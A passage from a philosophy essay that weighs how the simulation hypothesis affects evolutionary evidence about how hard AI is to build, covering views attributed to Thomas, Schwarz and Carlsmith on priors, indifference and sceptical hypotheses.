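- If their simulations are invented and have a 10 per cent chance of such a record, seeing one multiplies the odds by 10/25, or 0.4.

In the first case, the record makes simulation more likely, but the simulators copied it from their own past, so it remains good evidence about evolution. In the second, the record would be worthless if we were simulated, but seeing it makes simulation less likely. The two dangerous steps of the chain both hold only if simulators invent encouraging records more often than unsimulated people find them. Even then, such a record can still favour easy AI because it is evidence that simulators exist, as the bottom row of the earlier table shows.

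Thomas's argument also needs most of our other evidence to be irrelevant to whether we are simulated. He sees a difficulty here, because we seem to know that the universe is over 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators could save effort by making a small inhabited region look like part of such a universe, so knowing that ours really is old and vast, or that evolution really took 4 billion years, would be good evidence that we are not simulated. Thomas tentatively suggests that we may know only that the universe *appears* this way. The evolutionary argument would then have to start from the weaker claim that intelligence appears to have evolved.

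### Schwarz's low starting probability

Schwarz would reject the chain's second step by giving simulation scenarios a negligible probability before considering any evidence. He compares them to the hypothesis that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, which fits all our observations so far. We don't take that hypothesis seriously, and we couldn't learn anything from experience if we did. He thinks simulation scenarios should be treated the same way because they make our experiences misleading or add a hidden layer of reality.

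Schwarz also thinks our evidence counts somewhat against them. Most programs that generated experiences would generate poor and chaotic ones, whereas ours are rich and orderly. One could object that simulators would want orderly worlds, but he answers that we aren't entitled to assume anything in advance about their aims, or even that the computers have owners.

The simulation argument then fails because of the indifference principle. Even if most people with experiences like yours were simulated, you wouldn't have to think that you probably were, because your being simulated was so improbable to begin with. If the chance of an invented world is one in a million, the record in the worked example favours easy AI by almost exactly 4 to 1, as it did when we ignored simulation.

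Schwarz admits that this begs the question against anyone who believes that we are simulated, but he doesn't think we should argue with sceptics on their own terms. That policy is fair when nothing we know gives us a reason to expect the sceptical hypothesis to be true, but the case for the simulation hypothesis starts from ordinary evidence about what computers can do.

One of Carlsmith's examples makes the policy harder to accept. In it, you are a scientist in a white room, about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people with exactly your experiences, including that of being about to press the button. Carlsmith would be uncomfortable feeling sure that he was the original, even if the copies differed only in the random specks of light in their vision. Schwarz's principle appears to permit that confidence, although a billion people who had it would be mistaken. Schwarz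 could reply that the scientist has specific evidence of a machine that makes copies, whereas we have never seen anyone simulate a person.
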